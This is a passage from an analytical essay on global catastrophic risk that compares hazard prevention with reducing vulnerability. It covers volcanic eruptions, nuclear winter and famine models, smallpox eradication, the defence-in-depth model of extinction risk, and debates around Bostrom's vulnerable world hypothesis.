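Nearly all the reduction in risk therefore has to come from preparation. Near the volcano, this means giving people enough warning to leave. Only 27 per cent of eruptions since 1950 had a seismometer nearby, and volcanologists have been asking for a dedicated monitoring satellite for more than twenty years. Evacuation would have saved many of the people who died on Tambora's slopes, but it would not have prevented crop failures on other continents.

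For the rest of the world, the main protection is stored food. Global cereal stocks equal about 30 per cent of a year's consumption, so they could in principle cover the loss if an eruption cut harvests by 10 per cent for two years. But China holds about half of them, and a poor country that imports its grain might be unable to afford it after a bad harvest. Mani and Cassidy expect a very large eruption to cause losses of several trillion dollars. They note that governments spend hundreds of millions of dollars a year on asteroids while volcanoes have no coordinated funding, although a volcanic catastrophe is hundreds of times more likely. This is a good reason to spend more on volcanoes, but not to spend less on asteroids, where the money removes more of the danger.

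### Why natural catastrophes depend on the state of civilisation

Mani and Cassidy note that the world now has eight times as many people and more than forty times as much trade as in 1815, which could make it more vulnerable to an eruption. Baum makes the same point more generally when he objects to judging natural risks by humanity's long survival.

One formula for a record with no failures estimates the chance of failure in each period as

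P = 1 / (3n)

where n is the number of periods that have passed safely. With 200,000 years of human history, the chance of extinction is about 1.7 in a million a year, or 0.17 per cent in a thousand years.

Baum objects that the formula assumes a constant risk. Natural hazards may have stayed roughly constant while the people exposed to them changed. For 99.9 per cent of human history, solar storms did almost no harm because there were no power grids, satellites or pipelines to damage. Estimates of how often a storm as strong as the one in 1859 occurs range from once in 100 years to once in 500. Early humans may have lived through hundreds of such storms without noticing, so their survival doesn't show how a modern city would fare.

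Early humans survived the eruption of Toba in Indonesia about 75,000 years ago, which threw out roughly 20,000 times as much material as Eyjafjallajökull did in 2010. Some researchers used to think it had nearly wiped out the species, but more recent climate models suggest that the parts of Africa where people lived cooled by less than 4 degrees. This makes extinction from a similar eruption seem less likely, but people today depend on harvests and world trade, which early humans did not have.

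Baum thinks the severity of every natural hazard except a nearby exploding star depends on human activity. Such an explosion would kill everyone whatever they did, and by one estimate its chance is three in a billion a year. Baum suggests that it may be better to drop the distinction between natural and human-made catastrophes.

His argument removes a reason for confidence without showing that the risk is high, and he says its size remains uncertain. Putting 200 years of industrial civilisation into the same formula gives a one in 600 chance of collapse each year, or about 15 per cent a century. That number is not credible, because it results almost entirely from the shortness of the record. Modern civilisation has also gained defences, including weather forecasts, vaccines and a large surplus of grain that farmers now feed to animals.

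Baum's view also depends on how much a collapse matters compared with extinction. If survivors would almost certainly rebuild, the long record of survival is evidence about most of what is at stake for humanity's long-term future. It is evidence about much less if survivors might not rebuild, or if one cares mainly about the people alive at the time.

### Nuclear winter: fewer weapons or more food

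Burning cities could have much the same effect as a volcanic eruption. *Public health and nuclear winter* explains that smoke from large fires may rise into the stratosphere, where no rain washes it out. It then spreads around the globe and blocks sunlight for years. Soot stays up longer than volcanic sulphur because sunlight heats it and lifts it higher.

Xia and colleagues (2022) modelled the famine that would follow. They used a climate model to simulate the effects of six amounts of soot, then estimated harvests, fish catches and livestock in each country from the results. The five smaller amounts represent wars between India and Pakistan, and the largest represents a war between Russia and the United States and its allies that also reaches China.

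| Soot (million tonnes) | Weapons | Yield of each (kilotons) | Killed by the explosions | Without food by the end of the second year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 15 | 27 million | 255 million |
| 16 | 250 | 15 | 52 million | 926 million |
| 27 | 250 | 50 | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| 37 | 250 | 100 | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| 47 | 500 | 100 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 150 | 4,400 | 100 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

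Five million tonnes of soot would cool the world's farmland by up to 1.5 degrees and cut the calories crops yield by 7 per cent over the first five years. With 150 million tonnes, farmland would cool by up to 14.8 degrees and crop calories would fall by about 90 per cent in the third and fourth years.

The last column comes from a calculation about food supply and isn't a forecast of deaths. It assumes that all international food trade stops, that people eat everything in storage during the first year, and that they eat half the grain now fed to animals. Each country then gives 1,911 kilocalories a day to as many people as it can and nothing to the rest. The calculation uses the 2010 population of 6.7 billion and doesn't subtract people the war has already killed. It also assumes that farmers don't switch to hardier crops. These assumptions make the famine worse, but the model also leaves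 out shortages of fuel and fertiliser, which would make it even worse.

The results depend heavily on the assumption about trade. Xia and colleagues estimate that even with normal harvests and no soot, ending food trade would leave about 5 per cent of people, or 350 million, without enough domestic food. That is more than in the first row of the table, where people also eat grain meant for animals. If countries shared all food equally, there would be enough for everyone with 5 million tonnes of soot, and even with 47 million tonnes if people also ate all the animal feed and wasted no food at home. So in most of these scenarios, the number of people who starve could range from hardly any to billions, depending on vulnerability.

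#### What food preparation could achieve

In *Food system adaptation and maintaining trade could mitigate global famine*, Rivers, Hinge and colleagues (2024) asked what could be done in the worst of the six cases. Their model calculates the best use of the available food month by month over ten years. It can add "resilient foods", which depend less on the present climate, such as seaweed, cold-tolerant crops planted in the tropics, greenhouse crops, sugar made from wood and straw in converted paper mills, and protein from bacteria that feed on natural gas. The version submitted to the journal gives these results for the share of the world's minimum calorie needs met in the worst month.

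| Measures, each added to those above | Without food trade | With food trade |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | |
| Less waste; most animal feed and biofuel crops go to people | 29% | 52% |
| Stored food rationed for the coldest years, people fed before animals | 51% | 69% |
| Resilient foods | 68% | 109% |

The measures do more good together than separately. Resilient foods add 17 percentage points without trade and 40 with it, because a country with a long coastline can grow more seaweed than its people can eat, and ships and trucks can carry the surplus to people inland. Without trade, about 2.6 billion of today's eight billion people would have no food even if every country made all the other preparations.

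Rivers and colleagues estimate that research, pilot plants and response plans would cost $30 million to $300 million before the disaster. Even the high end is less than the cost of DART. Building the farms and factories would cost far more and would have to happen after a nuclear war. The seaweed farms alone would need about 70,000 tonnes of synthetic rope a day, about 300 times recent production. The greenhouses would cover 190 million hectares, almost the area of Mexico. Rivers and colleagues describe their analysis as a best case. It leaves out damage to power grids, ports and banks, and any loss of trade in seed and fertiliser.

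Cooperation is the weakest assumption. Governments banned food exports during the rice price rises of 2007–08, at the start of COVID-19 in 2020 and after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, all far smaller shocks than a nuclear war. Rivers and colleagues consider widespread bans likely after a nuclear war unless countries have agreed beforehand to keep trading, and a few large exporters could set off a cascade of bans. Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues (2025), in *Food trade disruption after global catastrophes*, modelled trade in wheat, maize, soybeans and rice and likewise concluded that the system withstands minor disruptions but is vulnerable to major ones. Food-importing countries would gain most from an agreement, but it would depend on exporters keeping it.

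*Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025) considers whether the United States, without trade, could start making food without outdoor plants before its stores ran out. It treats a total loss of agriculture as a limiting case, since even a nuclear winter would probably leave some crops. Neither food nor trade would prevent skin cancers caused by ultraviolet radiation, but *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) found that changes in skin-cancer deaths after a war would be far smaller than the toll from blast, radiation and famine.

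#### How much soot would a war produce?

All these results depend on how much soot reaches the stratosphere, and scientists disagree about that. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins contrast the estimates of Xia and colleagues with those of Reisner and colleagues, who predict that fires would make less soot and spread it less widely. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a committee review requested by the US Congress, found large gaps in the evidence at nearly every step. Researchers know little about how much there is to burn in a modern city, whether rubble smothers or feeds a fire, how high the smoke would rise, and how much soot rain would remove as it rises.

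The committee also thought that many studies assumed too large a war. It judged that a country would probably use about half of its arsenal, and the committee's largest scenario has 2,000 warheads, compared with 4,400 in the worst case above. It wanted future studies to include strikes on military targets outside cities, which would produce less soot, but it did not calculate how much less cooling would follow. Some of the missing data are now becoming available. *COMBUST* (2025), for example, estimates the mass of combustible material in built-up areas across the mainland United States.

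Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, points out that scientists at universities and civilian agencies mostly predict severe cooling, while those at the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons mostly doubt it. If nuclear winter would be severe, even a successful first strike would starve the country that launched it, which weakens the case for weapons built to strike first. Ross thinks neither side is politically neutral but is more critical of the laboratories, which don't collaborate with the university teams. The laboratories' interest in the answer is a good reason to check their assumptions, but it doesn't show that they are wrong. A United Nations panel is due to report in 2027.

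The dispute matters more for preparing food supplies than for arms control. If the doubters are right, the explosions alone in a nuclear war would still kill tens or hundreds of millions of people, and stored food could not save them. Preparing food supplies would lose much of its value against nuclear war but would still help after a large volcanic eruption.

#### What arms reduction has achieved

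The world's nuclear powers have cut their combined arsenals by over 80 per cent, from more than 70,000 warheads in the 1980s to about 12,500, which shows that people can greatly reduce a hazard they create. The cuts also probably reduced the worst damage a war could do. The Congressional Budget Office projected in 2025 that American nuclear forces would cost $946 billion over ten years. Because weapons are so expensive to keep, money is not the main obstacle to further cuts.

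However, the table of soot scenarios suggests that cuts reduce the famine slowly until very few weapons are left. Halving 100-kiloton weapons from 500 to 250 reduces the number of people without food only from 2.5 billion to 2.1 billion, and those 250 weapons are 2 per cent of the present total. Unless governments eliminate almost all their weapons, most of the benefit has to come from making war less likely, which fewer warheads don't guarantee. Governments can also reverse the cuts. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins list the failure to renew New START, which limited American and Russian long-range weapons, among the reasons for concern.

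Prevention is still the better outcome, because it saves the people in the cities as well as those who would starve. But a government can't disarm its rivals by itself, while it can start storing food and testing resilient crops without anyone else's agreement. Preparation seems unlikely to make leaders much less afraid of starting a war, because the explosions alone would kill so many of their own citizens.

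### Smallpox

Smallpox killed around 300 million people in the twentieth century and now infects nobody. Vaccination made people less vulnerable without changing the virus, and once enough of them were immune in the right places, the virus could no longer spread.

Let R be the average number of people whom one patient infects when nobody is immune. If a fraction p of the population is immune and people mix at random, each patient infects only R(1 − p) others. The outbreak shrinks if that number is below 1, which requires

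p > 1 − 1/R

For R = 5, the threshold is 1 − 1/5, or 80 per cent.

| Share immune | New infections per patient when R = 5 |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5 |
| 60% | 2 |
| 80% | 1 |
| 90% | 0.5 |

The right-hand column is the same quantity as m in a cascade, the average number of further failures that each failure causes. At 90 per cent immunity, an infected traveller leads to an average of two cases, including the traveller's own, before the outbreak ends. The vaccine therefore also protected people who never received it. If the vaccine works in 95 per cent of those who receive it, reaching the threshold requires vaccinating 84 per cent of people.

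When the World Health Organization intensified its campaign against smallpox in 1967, the disease was still causing an estimated 10 million to 15 million cases a year. The plan relied on vaccinating at least 80 per cent of people in each affected country. But in a crowded district where each case would infect 10 others if no one were immune, stopping the spread would require 90 per cent coverage. People also don't mix at random, and those whom vaccinators missed often lived close together. Smallpox kept spreading in parts of India with high reported coverage.

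A shortage of smallpox vaccine in eastern Nigeria in late 1966 led to a better method, ring vaccination. William Foege, an American doctor, asked missionaries with radios to report every case. His team then vaccinated the patients' households, their other contacts and the surrounding villages. The outbreak stopped within months, although far fewer than 80 per cent of people in the region had received the vaccine. Ring vaccination raises immunity only where the virus is likely to spread next. If a patient would otherwise infect five of 20 contacts, vaccinating 18 of the 20 in time cuts the expected infections to 0.5, regardless of vaccine coverage in the rest of the country.

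Ring vaccination worked because smallpox was unusually easy to trace. Patients had an obvious rash and were infectious mainly after they fell ill. About two weeks passed between one case and the next, and the vaccine could still protect someone a few days after infection. The virus also had no animal host to survive in. Vaccinators have much less time when a disease spreads before symptoms appear, as COVID-19 does.

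The last naturally acquired case of smallpox occurred in Somalia in October 1977. The eradication campaign had cost about $300 million since 1967. That is close to the price of DART before adjusting for inflation, but a dollar bought several times as much then. Eradication also saved money every year because countries could stop vaccinating.

Eradicating smallpox has left people more vulnerable to the virus, however, because most people born since the 1970s have no immunity. In 1978 the virus escaped from a laboratory in Birmingham, England, and killed a medical photographer. Two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, still keep samples. The chance of an outbreak is now very small, but each patient would infect more people than in 1977, so some governments still store vaccine.

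### Which features of a hazard decide the matter

Removing a hazard works best when people can find it before it does harm and have a tool that works on each instance. Smallpox cases and asteroids that threaten cities met both conditions, but magma chambers meet neither. Nuclear weapons are easy to find, since governments know roughly who has them, but removing them requires the consent of their owners, who can also build more.

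Preparation is more valuable when several hazards would cause the same kind of harm. Rivers and colleagues cite rough yearly chances of one in a million for a large asteroid or comet impact, one in 10,000 for a supervolcano and one in 100 for a nuclear war. Even if only one nuclear war in ten darkened the sky, preventing all such impacts would avoid about 0.1 per cent of the expected sunlight losses. Resilient foods would help in all three cases. They would help less if the same disaster also destroyed ports and ended trade, as a nuclear war might but a remote eruption would not.

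Severity limits what preparation can do. Stored grain can cover a harvest that falls by a tenth, but not several years of harvests that fall by nine tenths, and it can't protect anyone from the direct blast of an asteroid or a bomb. For hazards that spread from person to person, reducing vulnerability also reduces the hazard, because each person who becomes immune is one fewer who can pass it on.

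## How to divide effort between hazard, exposure and vulnerability

Anyone with a fixed budget needs a way to compare the next million dollars spent on preventing a catastrophe with the next million spent on surviving one. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, offer a simple model for this. A threat has to get past three defences before it kills everyone. Prevention keeps it from causing a catastrophe, response keeps the catastrophe from becoming global, and resilience keeps enough people alive to rebuild. The probability of extinction is therefore

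p = c × g × e

where c is the probability that the threat causes a catastrophe, g is the probability that this catastrophe becomes global, and e is the probability that the global catastrophe ends in extinction. If terrorists tried to release an engineered virus, for example, checks on laboratory staff would lower c, quarantine would lower g, and isolated communities would lower e.

Multiplying average scores for hazard and vulnerability gives the wrong answer when the two are correlated. This product avoids the problem because g covers only cases in which a catastrophe has happened, and e covers only cases in which it has become global.

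The three letters don't match hazard, exposure and vulnerability one for one.

| Letter | Defence | What it mostly depends on | What else affects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| c | Prevention | How likely the hazard is | Vulnerability, because a shock that buildings withstand never becomes a catastrophe |
| g | Response | How many people the harm reaches and how well they cope | How severe the hazard is |
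| e | Resilience | Whether some people stay out of reach or can recover | How severe the hazard is |

Exposure is not a separate variable. Reducing it can lower g, as quarantine does, or e, as a refuge does. "Resilience" is used more narrowly here than usual, to mean the ability of humanity as a whole to recover from a global catastrophe, so food stocks that keep a famine from becoming global count as response. The variable p is the probability of a single outcome, not an expected loss, so a catastrophe that killed seven billion people but left the rest able to recover would add nothing to it.

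### Why the size of a cut matters less than its proportion

Suppose that c is 0.1, g is 0.5 and e is 0.02, so that p is 0.001.

| Change | New value of p |
|---|---|
| Halve c, g or e | 0.0005 |
| Cut c by 0.01, to 0.09 | 0.0009 |
| Cut g by 0.01, to 0.49 | 0.00098 |
| Cut e by 0.01, to 0.01 | 0.0005 |

A cut of 0.01 removes a tenth of c, a fiftieth of g or half of e, so percentage points are a poor basis for comparing programmes. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues advise asking how many times one could halve each factor with the money available.

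They add that a factor close to 1 may be especially hard to halve. If each of 1,000 laboratories had a 1 per cent chance of releasing a deadly virus, a release would be almost certain, and regulators would have to close 931 of them to bring the chance down to a half. If there were only ten laboratories, closing five would halve the chance. A catastrophe caused by a large asteroid would almost certainly be global, so they would spend nothing on g and divide the money between deflecting asteroids and securing food. A very small factor can also be hard to halve, because the remaining cases are the ones that get past every existing defence.

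Their other main piece of advice is to spread a large budget over all three defences. This depends on diminishing returns, meaning that each further halving of the same factor costs more than the last. The multiplication alone doesn't justify it, because halving any one factor reduces the risk by the same amount. If halving e always cost less than halving c or g, the whole budget should go to e. Suppose that the first halving costs $4 million for c, $2 million for g and $1 million for e, and that the cost doubles with each further halving of the same factor.

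| Budget | Halvings of c | Halvings of g | Halvings of e | p falls to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 of its first value |
| $5 million | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1/8 |
| $17 million | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1/64 |

The smallest budget should go entirely to the cheapest factor. The largest should be split fairly evenly, with $4 million for c, $6 million for g and $7 million for e. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues accept that spreading the money tends to be best only when the budget is large.

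Extra effort doesn't always bring diminishing returns. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2026) models civilisations that collapse and recover, and finds that small improvements near a threshold can greatly increase the share of time a civilisation keeps functioning, while the same improvements far from it achieve little. Where such a threshold exists, spreading a budget thinly could leave every defence too weak to work. The model can't show how close the real world is to one.

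Halving c also halves p only if the catastrophes prevented are as dangerous as those that still happen. Suppose c consists of a 0.09 chance of accidents that humanity would survive and a 0.01 chance of deliberate attacks that account for all the extinction risk. Preventing half of the accidents would lower c to 0.055 but leave p at 0.001. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) describes a milder version, in which prevention mainly stops recoverable events. Total risk falls, but the remaining catastrophes are harder to recover from. An agency that counted only catastrophes prevented would overestimate how much it had reduced extinction risk.

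Defences can also interfere with each other. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give the example of travel restrictions that slow a pandemic but delay research on a cure. Their model leaves out such interactions and the question of how to divide money between different threats.

### When several hazards share a vulnerability

We can extend the model to several threats by calculating p for each one and adding the results. Suppose there are five, each with a 0.002 chance of causing extinction. The total is about 0.01. (The exact figure is 0.00996, because simple addition double-counts cases where more than one threat would cause extinction.) Removing one threat completely lowers the total to 0.008. If all five would do their damage through the same weakness, such as a lack of food, making that weakness 30 per cent less deadly would lower the total to 0.007.

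The two options are equally good when the shared programme achieves a cut of 20 per cent, since each threat makes up a fifth of the total. More generally, the shared programme prevents more extinction risk when

s × q > w

where s is the proportion by which it cuts the risks it affects, q is the share of the total that those risks make up, and w is the share that comes from the hazard one could remove instead. The table applies this to four cases, each with a total risk of 0.01.

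| Five hazards | Total after removing the largest | Total after a 30% cut through preparation | Cut needed to match removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 each, preparation helps against all | 0.008 | 0.007 | 20% |
| 0.002 each, preparation helps against three | 0.008 | 0.0082 | 33% |
| One of 0.006 and four of 0.001, preparation helps against all | 0.004 | 0.007 | 60% |
| One of 0.006 and four of 0.001, preparation fails against the largest | 0.004 | 0.0088 | Impossible |

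The case for preparation weakens quickly when one hazard accounts for most of the risk or when preparation does little against some hazards. In the last row, even perfect preparation would leave a risk of 0.006, more than removing the largest hazard would leave.

People can seldom remove a hazard completely. If a programme could only halve one of five equal hazards, preparation would match it by cutting vulnerability to all five by just 10 per cent. If removing one of the hazards entirely cost three times as much as cutting vulnerability to all five by 30 per cent, preparation would prevent four and a half times as much risk per dollar.

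Some weaknesses affect all three defences. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call these risk factors and give poor global governance as an example. Countries that can't cooperate are worse at preventing a war, containing an epidemic and rebuilding afterwards. If better cooperation cut c, g and e by 10 per cent each, p would fall by 27 per cent, because 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 is 0.729. Across all five hazards, that would reduce risk nearly as much as the 30 per cent cut above.

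A past disaster can be a risk factor too. In the deadliest accident in aviation history, two planes collided on a runway. Planes had diverted to that airport after a terrorist attack at another one, and controllers couldn't keep taxiing planes off the runway because of the congestion. Neither the attack nor the congestion would have killed those passengers by itself.

Yang and Sandberg (2022), in *Collective Intelligence as Infrastructure for Reducing Broad Global Catastrophic Risks*, propose working on a very broad weakness, the poor reasoning and decisions that groups often produce. They argue that governments and scientific communities that reasoned and decided better would cope better with pandemics, nuclear war and many other dangers. The effect wouldn't have to be large, because a 2 per cent cut in all five risks would do as much good as a 10 per cent cut in one of them. But it is much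 easier to tell whether an asteroid has changed course than whether better group decisions have made extinction 2 per cent less likely. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues leave open whether the next dollar would do more good against particular hazards or against the factors behind them.

### Hazards that nobody has foreseen

The possibility of unknown hazards seems a strong argument for reducing vulnerability, because nobody can deflect a hazard they have never thought of. Suppose a sixth hazard, unknown to everyone, also carries a risk of 0.002, bringing the total to 0.012. Removing a known hazard lowers the total to 0.010, while cutting vulnerability to all six by 30 per cent lowers it to 0.0084. Preparation now needs to cut vulnerability by only 17 per cent, instead of 20, to match removing a known hazard.

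However, this assumes that the preparations would also work against the unknown hazard. If they didn't, they would lower the total to 0.009 and the break-even would still be 20 per cent. Food stores would probably help against an unforeseen cause of crop failure, but they would do nothing against a physics experiment that destroyed the planet. Unknown hazards therefore strengthen the case for preparation only as far as they resemble known ones.

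People can also help prevent dangers they haven't identified. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend regular searches for new threats, safety rules for institutions that do novel research, and ways to warn those in charge. They distinguish dangers that a few people could set off unknowingly from those that build up because many people don't know about the damage. Asbestos was a smaller example of the second kind, since builders used it widely before anyone realised it caused disease.

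Two episodes in the development of nuclear weapons show that this kind of checking can succeed or fail. Nick Bostrom (2019) recounts in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that in 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Scientists calculated that it would not, and they were right. In 1954, scientists expected the Castle Bravo test to produce an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons, but it produced 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not contribute. If the mistake had been in the earlier calculation, everyone would have died, and no amount of stored food would have saved them.

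### Do researchers pay too much attention to hazards?

Cremer and Kemp, who both worked in the field, made the best-known criticism of how researchers study extinction. In *Democratising Risk* (2024), a book chapter that grew out of their 2021 paper, they argue that the field's most influential texts equate risk with hazard. These texts focus on whether each of a few threats, such as engineered pandemics, nuclear war and asteroids, could kill everyone. Liu, Lauta and Maas made a similar criticism in 2018, but Cremer and Kemp go further and call "Is this an existential risk?" a naive question. They would instead ask how much a process raises the overall chance of extinction in the world as it is, and how.

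Suppose climate change could never kill everyone by itself, but raises the risk from each of the five hazards, currently 0.002, by 10 per cent because it causes wars and damages harvests. It then adds 0.001 to the total risk, half as much as any one of the five. A researcher who looked only for single hazards that could kill everyone would count its contribution as zero.

Cremer and Kemp also think that the search for one decisive hazard favours speculative threats. A complete story of extinction is easier to tell about a technology that doesn't exist yet, because few facts can contradict it. This is a fair warning, but answering their own question also requires speculation. The 10 per cent above is invented, and estimating the real figure would mean tracing the effects of climate change through food prices, politics and war. That may be harder than estimating the chance of an asteroid impact.

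Whether Cremer and Kemp's criticism should change how people spend money depends on how the risk is distributed. If it is spread over many hazards that work through the same weaknesses, researchers who study hazards separately will miss the best options. If one hazard accounts for most of it, as in the last two rows of the table of five hazards, concentrating on that hazard is reasonable. Many of the researchers they criticise believe that a few new technologies account for most of the risk. Cremer and Kemp distrust the estimates behind that belief, so the two sides disagree more about the numbers than the formula. Cremer and Kemp don't want people to stop studying hazards.

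Cremer and Kemp argue in part for doing more about hazards. They suggest that many researchers accept a form of technological determinism, the belief that people will inevitably build any technology that is possible and useful. Someone who believes this will see little point in asking how to avoid exposing humanity to a dangerous technology. They ask why researchers so rarely discuss stopping such technologies. A technology that nobody builds can't harm anyone, so a ban that worked would reduce c to zero, and no reduction in vulnerability could do better.

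The ban on weather modification in war is encouraging evidence that bans can work. The United States tried to lengthen the monsoon during the Vietnam War to disrupt enemy supplies. A 1976 convention then prohibited such methods, and further research seems to have largely stopped. But changing the weather was probably never as useful to an army as nuclear weapons, so governments gave up less by agreeing to this ban than they would by banning nuclear weapons.

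### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, and some grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. As an example, he imagines that anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion with a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery. It was largely luck that nuclear weapons need materials that are hard to make.

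Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from committing serious crimes, no authority can reliably settle the gravest disputes between states, and people have such varied motives that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them too. Devastation means the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade, or something equally bad. Bostrom doesn't claim to know that the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

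| Bostrom's name for the example | Why devastation becomes likely | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Easy nukes | Almost anyone can cause mass destruction, and a few people want to | Policing that stops nearly every attempt |
| Safe first strike | Powerful states gain by attacking before their rivals do | An authority that can bind states |
| Worse global warming | Many people profit from acts that each do slight harm, and the harm adds up | Enforceable agreements between states |
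| Surprising strangelets | A physics experiment or other new technology destroys the world by accident | More caution and research before using it |

Bostrom's argument is mainly for controlling hazards, even though he uses the word "vulnerable". He uses "vulnerability" to mean a dangerous technology combined with a lack of control over its use, which makes c high. In the easy-nukes example, stronger buildings would save few people in a city under nuclear attack, so g would be hard to reduce as well.

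Bostrom estimates that halving the number of people who want to destroy civilisation might cut the risk from easily used weapons by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows how many attackers a new weapon would require. Suppose the number is between 1 and 1,000, and each tenfold range (1 to 10, 10 to 100 and 100 to 1,000) is equally likely. Then 1,000 willing attackers would be certain to cause devastation, and 500 would still cause it in 90 per cent of cases, because they would fall short only if the weapon needed more than 500. If the range extended to a million instead, and a million people were willing, halving them would cut the risk by 5 per cent.

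This result is a reason to be careful when comparing halvings. Halving the number of attackers, laboratories or warheads is different from halving c, and may hardly change c.

According to Bostrom, stopping almost every attempt would work in principle. He describes a system in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, and software alerts officers to suspicious behaviour. He supposes that it might cost $140 per person a year, or about $1.1 trillion for today's population. Like a reduction in shared vulnerability, this system would lower the risk from many technologies at once, including ones nobody has invented. But it would do so by stopping attempts, so a measure can be broad without addressing vulnerability.

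The same arithmetic has to include the danger of the surveillance system itself. If surveillance removed 80 per cent of a 0.002 risk, it would lower the risk by 0.0016. If it also created more than a 0.0016 chance of a permanent worldwide dictatorship, the total risk of existential catastrophe would rise, because such a dictatorship would be a permanent loss of humanity's potential, which counts as an existential catastrophe. Bostrom discusses this danger but doesn't say whether the system would do more good than harm overall. He argues that societies may have to build some of it in advance, because a dangerous discovery could spread within days.

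Cremer and Kemp object that an authoritarian state could take over such a system. They also cite a study of natural disasters in which more people died under governments that used more emergency powers, after adjusting for the disaster's severity. That is only a correlation, and a government may use more powers because its response is already failing, but it still counts against assuming that stronger control makes people safer.

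In a post also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson doubts that small groups are becoming able to do more damage. He says he has yet to see data showing such a trend for guns, germs, hacking or anything else. He also warns against designing policy around extreme cases. His doubt about the trend weakens the claim that the world is already growing more vulnerable in this way. It matters less to Bostrom's hypothesis, which concerns future inventions, because a single black ball could arrive without any earlier trend.

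Bostrom's more modest proposals involve both hazard and vulnerability. He suggests background checks for staff in some biological laboratories, and having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order instead of letting anyone buy a DNA synthesis machine. He also wants governments to speed up protective technologies, such as air filters and systems for detecting outbreaks, and slow down dangerous ones. Cremer and Kemp doubt that anyone can predict years ahead which technologies will prove safe, and think that a ban might be simpler. Bostrom partly agrees with them, since he also favours abandoning some lines of research, such as the use of lasers to enrich uranium, which could make nuclear weapons easier to build.

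### Prevention or resilience?

Prevention saves people who would otherwise die in the catastrophe, while resilience in Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' sense mainly helps the few who survive it, so it is unclear why anyone should spend similar amounts on both. Grilo (2024) argued in *Saving lives in normal times is better to improve the longterm future* that it may well be better to spend more on prevention than on response, and more on response than on resilience.

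Grilo assumed that saving a life matters more the further the population has fallen. If a catastrophe left one person in 1,000 alive, saving one more life would be worth 1,000 times as much as today. But he also assumed that the severity of catastrophes follows a power law, which makes the most severe ones much rarer. He fitted this distribution to the forecasts of people with strong records in prediction tournaments, who gave a 9 per cent chance that a catastrophe would kill over a tenth of humanity by 2100 and a 1 per cent chance of extinction. From these assumptions, he calculated that saving a life in the catastrophe with one survivor in 1,000 has about 35 per cent of the expected value of saving one in normal times.

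That percentage depends on Grilo's odd choice to compare equal steps in the ratio of the population before the catastrophe to the population after it. The step from 1 to 2 runs from no deaths to the death of half of humanity, while the step from 1,000 to 1,001 covers only the difference between 8 million survivors and 7.992 million. Adding up a wider range of ratios reverses the result. On Grilo's curve, the chance by 2100 of a catastrophe that leaves between 8 million and 80 million people is about 1.35 per cent, and saving a life in such a catastrophe would be worth at least 100 times as much as saving one today. If preparing to save that life cost the same as saving one now, and the preparations lasted until 2100, their expected value would be at least 1.35 times as high.

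In the discussion that followed, Cotton-Barratt objected on different grounds. He thought that using a power law for this ratio assumes the answer, because it makes the worst catastrophes very unlikely. The largest events are sometimes far bigger than a power law predicts because they have a different cause from smaller ones, and a powerful new technology could be such a cause. Grilo replied that at the most extreme sizes, wars and solar storms are rarer than a power law predicts. Neither argument is conclusive, because nobody has data on catastrophes that kill most of humanity.

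But Cotton-Barratt agreed with much of the conclusion. He explained that the 2020 paper was only about preventing extinction, and that society should lean further towards response and especially prevention because these also serve many other values. Adding deaths to the first example shows how much difference this makes. Suppose a catastrophe kills 80 million people if it stays limited, four billion if it becomes global, and all eight billion if it ends in extinction.

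| Change | Extinction risk | Expected deaths | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.001 | 208 million | |
| Halve c | 0.0005 | 104 million | 104 million |
| Halve g | 0.0005 | 108 million | 100 million |
| Halve e | 0.0005 | 206 million | 2 million |

All three changes have the same effect on extinction, but halving c saves 52 times as many people as halving e, and halving g saves almost as many as halving c. Stronger food systems, vaccines and better hospitals mostly lower g, so the argument for prevention over resilience doesn't justify neglecting vulnerability. It mainly counts against measures that help only after most people have died, such as refuges.

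Even those measures can be worth more than prevention if they are cheap and one cares enough about future generations. Suppose that halving e costs a tenth as much as halving c, and that extinction means the loss of V future lives in addition to the eight billion present ones. The same money could buy ten programmes as good as halving e, perhaps against ten similar threats, so resilience is the better buy when

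10 × (2 million + 0.0005V) > 104 million + 0.0005V

which is true when V is more than about 19 billion. Humanity will reach that number within a few centuries if births continue at anything like today's rate. Someone who gives those future people no weight should choose prevention at these prices.

Donors strongly favour prevention, at least for nuclear war. Founders Pledge's *Philanthropy to the right of boom* examined grants on nuclear issues and found that at most one-thirtieth of the money went to limiting the harm after a first strike, including research on how to stop a small nuclear war from growing, food stores and civil defence. The true share is probably smaller, because Founders Pledge counted every doubtful grant towards it. The figure excludes government spending, and some military planners do work on these questions.

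Founders Pledge suggests several reasons for the imbalance. Some donors oppose nuclear weapons on principle and see disarmament as a goal in itself. Others think that nothing could limit a nuclear war once it began, or fear that preparing for one would make it seem survivable and therefore more likely. If that fear were justified, preparation would raise c while lowering g. With c at 0.1 and g at 0.5, preparation that halved g would still reduce the chance of a global catastrophe unless it at least doubled the chance of war.

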